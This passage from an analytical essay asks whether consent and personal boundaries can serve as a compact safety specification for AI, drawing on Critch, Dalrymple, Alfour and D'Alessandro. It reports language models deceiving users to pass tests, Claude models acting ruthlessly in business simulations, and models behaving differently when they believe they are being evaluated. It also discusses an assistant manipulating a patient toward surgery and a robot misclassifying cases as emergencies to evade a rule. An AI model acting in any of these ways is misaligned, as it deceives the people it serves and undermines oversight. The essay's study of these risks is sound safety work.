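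*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* takes the more pessimistic view that no finite list of duties would ensure humanity's survival, and that an AI which merely followed one could bring about a dystopia. This is hard to prove for every possible list, but Bob's plan and the AI that stops maintaining the economy show that respecting boundaries doesn't guarantee safety by itself. Respecting them would still protect Steve from being stabbed or poisoned.

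### Following a custom without sharing its purpose

Whether something crosses a boundary depends partly on custom, especially for data and reputation, and no measurement can settle how widely to draw boundaries. In the discussion of Steve's case, one participant came to doubt that it is always objective whether a boundary has been pierced, but thought that people could still prevent their boundaries from being pierced.

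However, a system can follow a custom without knowing what people value. A delivery robot can look up who owns a garden without knowing why anyone would want one. So the claim about crossings is false as it stands, but a weaker version seems true, namely that a system can identify most crossings from physical measurements and public conventions. Values still matter where no convention exists yet, as with software that infers which employees are pregnant. They also matter when designers decide which conventions to follow, since some conventions let a husband decide for his wife.

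Another commenter conjectured that someone will prove a more general difficulty. If the property required of a boundary is described without mentioning what is inside, the commenter expects that it will almost certainly be too weak to stop an adversary from damaging the person, or so strict that the property itself damages the person. The commenter calls this a counting argument, meaning that most possible properties would fail. But designers don't choose properties at random, so they could still find one that works, just as people write English sentences even though most strings of letters aren't English. The commenter also measures damage by the preferences of whoever is inside the boundary, which Critch was trying to avoid.

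### What a yes leaves out

The claim that a system can recognise consent from public signs is the weakest part of the argument, because several of the judgements involved depend on what people value:

- The system has to mention the risks that would matter to this patient.
- It has to distinguish a hard bargain from exploitation, which requires some idea of a fair price.
- It has to decide how far a yes extends, and how cautious it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
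- It has to do something when it gets no answer, and someone has to choose what.

The best reply is that knowing one person's view of one act takes much less information than knowing everything people value. Suppose the ways a woman's life could go differ in only 20 yes-or-no respects, such as whether she can have children and whether she can play the piano. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lives, and a full account of her values would have to include how any two of them compare. To find out whether she agrees to an operation, the system needs only one answer from her, because she compares the possible lives herself.

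The system still has to tell her which of the 20 things the operation might change. To do that, it needs a list of the kinds of things that matter to people, but not a measure of how much each one matters to her. This is much less than a full model of human values, and it's enough for most of what a surgeon has to disclose. The list doesn't settle questions about exploitation or defaults, where the system or its designers have to weigh some of these things themselves.

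A second reply is that the system can ask whenever it is unsure, but this helps only if it knows enough to be unsure. A system that didn't know that fertility matters to people would not be unsure about removing an ovary. It could instead ask before making any irreversible change, since it can largely identify those from physics and anatomy. But every cut leaves a scar, and patients don't want to be asked about each stitch, so the system would still need to know which irreversible changes are worth mentioning. The list of things that matter to people would again be enough to decide this. The questions would also have to be rare enough for people to read them.

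### Forbidding only catastrophes

Designers could need even less information about values if the rule covered only the worst crossings. *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* distinguishes crossings that destroy a boundary from those that leave it working. Stealing from a house is a violation, but burning the house down destroys the boundary. Entering a country illegally and overthrowing its government differ in the same way. In the post's view, preventing destruction matters more for keeping people safe.

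A rule that forbids only destruction would rarely need to account for consent, because almost nobody asks for an invasion or a pandemic. Euthanasia is the main exception. The rule would also allow surgery, since patients usually survive it with their boundaries intact.

But patients usually survive forced surgery too. A rule that covers only catastrophes avoids the difficulties of consent by not distinguishing surgery from assault. That may be acceptable for Dalrymple's original purpose of preventing catastrophe, but a hospital robot would need some other reason not to operate on people who refuse.

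### A guardian for each person

*Protecting agent boundaries* divides a violation, such as stabbing a cat, into three conditions: there was a threat, the threat reached the cat, and the cat failed to defend itself. Most safety rules try to remove threats or keep them at a distance, but one could also make potential victims better at defending themselves. One participant in the forum discussions suggested that everyone might have their own AI to defend their boundary.

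Other systems would then need only a very short rule: ask Steve's guardian before crossing Steve's boundary. The guardian would have to learn what Steve values, and Steve could correct its mistakes, but nobody would have to write down what everyone values. The guardian could also answer trivial questions for Steve, leaving him time to read the serious ones.

Another participant replied that this would require fairly low inequality. A rich man's guardian might easily outwit a pensioner's, and the company that supplies the pensioner's guardian might have interests of its own. The person who made the suggestion answered that people have always had unequal means of defending themselves, which is true, but a pensioner can now keep a billionaire out of her home by locking the door.

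Guardians would also have a lot of power over the people they protect. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* compares defending people from outside to keeping a child safe by never letting it leave the house, and favors making people stronger instead. A guardian that decided which messages reached Steve would be much like that child's parents.

A guardian's yes is also only a prediction that Steve would agree, unless he has already told it what to permit. It would be safer to let guardians refuse requests or pass them on to him, but not agree to anything serious. If a guardian wrongly refused, Steve would lose an opportunity, but he could check its refusals later. With that limit, guardians seem a promising way to keep the shared rule short, though each guardian would still contain a detailed model of one person's values.

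### Three cases

How much a system has to know varies widely between cases. Suppose a woman asks a robot nurse for a flu vaccination. Some vaccines contain gelatine from pigs, which some patients refuse for religious reasons. The robot only has to know that gelatine matters to some people and mention it to her. It can do this without knowing her religion or how devout she is.

Suppose a man collapses in the street and his heart stops. The robot can't ask him what he wants, but it needs only one fact about values, that nearly everyone wants to survive. That fact is no longer enough if he lives but remains unconscious, and his doctors have to choose between treatments that people disagree about. Even relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose in such cases.

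In the third case, a clinic's AI assistant chats with a woman every evening for a month. By the end she wants a facelift, which she had never considered before. Everything the assistant told her was true, it never threatened her, and she can list the risks. Her consent looks just like that of the woman who wanted a vaccination.

Two procedural rules would help. The system that persuaded her to have a facelift should not be the one that takes her consent, and someone independent should ask her again after a month without the assistant. The delay might catch a decision she would regret. But the record would look much the same if a friend had nagged her every evening to have a lump examined, and in that case a month's delay could kill her. To treat the two cases differently, the system must be able to rank examining a lump as more urgent than a facelift. And if she still wants the facelift after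 a month, no procedure can determine whether the assistant informed her or permanently changed how she sees her own face.

| | Requested vaccination | Unconscious stranger | Person talked into agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of consent | Her request and her answers | None | A clear yes |
| Facts the system must know | Her age and allergies, what she understands, and whether anyone is forcing her | Whether he can answer in time, has refused, or has someone better placed to help | The same as for the vaccination, plus what the persuader said, whether it was true and who gains |
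| Knowledge of values | Which ingredients and side effects matter to some people | Nearly everyone wants to survive | How urgent the treatment is, and which kinds of influence are legitimate |
| What to do if unsure | Ask her | Do only what can't wait | Wait if it is safe to, and let someone independent ask |

A short specification therefore works well for the vaccination and fairly well for the emergency, but only partly for the facelift. The facelift is harder because the assistant helped produce the decision it relies on. A system that carries out people's requests without trying to change them would rarely face this problem.

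### If machines have already learned what people mean

All this assumes that giving an AI system a full account of human values is very difficult. Dalrymple believed that when he began working on boundaries, but he has changed his mind. He described his new position in two conversations in January 2026. One was *Dialogue*, with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects to help people coordinate on slowing AI progress, and the other was with an interviewer called Vals.

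As a boy, Dalrymple expected that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that AlphaGo Zero changed his mind. It learned the board game Go without studying human games and beat an earlier version that had learned from people. He concluded that an AI could become dangerously capable without learning any human values, so he turned to containing such systems.

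Language models begin with human writing instead. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss Dalrymple's view that learning to predict this writing already gives a model a fairly good explanation of what it means to be good. He tested each new model for signs of wisdom and began to find them in 2025. He now thinks recent models have grasped a "natural abstraction" of goodness, meaning a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits how the world is. In January he put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still called unacceptable. In the later interview he put it at under 5%.

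His evidence is hard to assess because it comes mostly from long conversations with the models. He told the interviewer that he couldn't pass it on to anyone else and suggested that people have such conversations themselves. He also thought that two recent versions of Claude were steps in the wrong direction.

Alfour disagrees that anyone, human or machine, has discovered such an abstraction. He thinks people reason tolerably about morality only in situations close to ordinary experience, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how one asks. If morality were like computing integrals, he would expect whole classes of moral problems to have agreed solutions by now. Dalrymple replied that people worked out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. Alfour thinks a model can learn people's understanding of goodness more easily than goodness itself.

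To handle consent, a system may need only people's ordinary understanding of it. A robot surgeon doesn't have to discover what goodness ultimately is to recognize that "leave my ovaries alone" is a refusal. Alfour's objection is stronger for new kinds of boundary crossing, such as a robot that maps every object in a house, because people have no settled understanding of them for the system to learn.

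If Dalrymple is right, designers could tell a system to respect consent and rely on the concept of consent it has learned. The instruction would be short, but the knowledge needed to apply it would be spread through billions of numbers inside the model. Critch wanted boundaries that different observers could verify, and nobody can verify a concept by reading those numbers.

### Consenting to be changed

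While discussing whether parents should select embryos for their genes, Alfour remarked that self-modification is "very hard to fully consent to" and added that widespread selection would amount to humanity modifying itself. Dalrymple had approved of selection that gives parents new options and condemned selection forced on them. But the parents' freedom to choose doesn't show that the future child consents, and one family can't consent for a society in which such selection becomes normal.

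The two men also disagreed about how language models are already changing the people who use them. Alfour thinks that anyone who talks to a language model for long enough comes to think differently, and that intelligence offers almost no protection. Dalrymple agrees that people change, but thinks they can shape the process by insisting on honesty and challenging subtle deceptions, so that they endorse the overall effect. In late 2024 and again in 2025, he took a week away from language models and talked to people before deciding whether to continue.

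Alfour considers this advice harmful. He argues that if you challenge ever subtler lies until you no longer notice any, you may only have reached the limit of what you can detect. As with the facelift, the person who endorses the change is the person it produced. Dalrymple recognises that his own case invites the same suspicion, because talking to language models restored his confidence that goodness is a natural abstraction. A week away is a sensible check, but a short one after more than a thousand hours of conversation. He also thinks some people should stay uninfluenced by language models, so that they can help judge more legitimately which ideas of goodness to approve.

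Dalrymple thinks it moderately likely that a superintelligence which reliably acted well would change only a few things in the world at a time, to preserve people's informed consent. Alfour thinks it might, but points out that no such system exists. He believes companies racing to build more powerful AI are already violating other people's informed consent.

### Understanding consent and respecting it

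A system can understand consent and still ignore it. Dalrymple says that language models in 2026 often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in the exam. He blames part of the problem on training that rewards models for passing tests, since deception is one way to pass them. He wouldn't trust the models with critical systems unless they had to use tools that formally verify their work.

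Dalrymple's explanation of another case suggests that a model's behaviour can also depend on what it thinks is at stake. Claude models have behaved ruthlessly in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs. Dalrymple suspects, though he says he can't prove it, that Anthropic's training taught them to treat evaluations as games in which breaking the rules is fine. If so, a model might respect consent when it believes a patient is real and ignore it when it believes she is simulated, which would endanger any real patient it mistook for a simulated one.

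D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, makes the distinction more formally. On his account, a morally aligned AI must be able to evaluate almost any action, its rules must have a good claim to being moral, and those rules must largely guide what it does. An AI that weighted moral permissibility at 0.2 and efficient use of resources at 0.8 would not qualify, even if its moral judgements were excellent. Testers who ask a model whether a patient has consented must therefore also watch what it does when the patient's refusal is inconvenient.

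He also argues that we can't be more confident that a system is moral than we are that its designers chose the right rules, that training instilled them, that the system applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it can't apply them exactly. If each of these four conditions had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be about 66%.

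Dalrymple proposes making AI systems act in groups because individual systems may be unreliable. If a single system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying its users on any given day, it would have about a 31% chance of doing so at least once in a year. If 20 such systems had to decide by majority, and their failures were independent, the chance that 11 or more would go wrong on the same day would be about 2 in 10²⁸. But copies of one model may well fail together, and if they all shared the same flaw, the group would be no safer than one of them. Dalrymple thinks that giving the systems different instructions would probably make them different enough, but this is an empirical claim, and the group's added safety largely depends on it.

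D'Alessandro recommends putting safety before moral alignment when the two conflict and a catastrophe is possible, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction. A similar argument applies to removing a patient's ovary, which also can't be undone. If a robot surgeon understands consent and reliably respects it, a fixed requirement to get a clear yes before removing an organ will rarely stop it from doing anything it should do. If it understands consent but doesn't reliably respect it, the requirement could save the organ, provided that something other than the robot enforces it. The main drawback is the risk to unconscious patients who need an organ removed at once, so the requirement would need an exception for emergencies. That exception would give a robot trying to get around the requirement a reason to classify other cases as emergencies.
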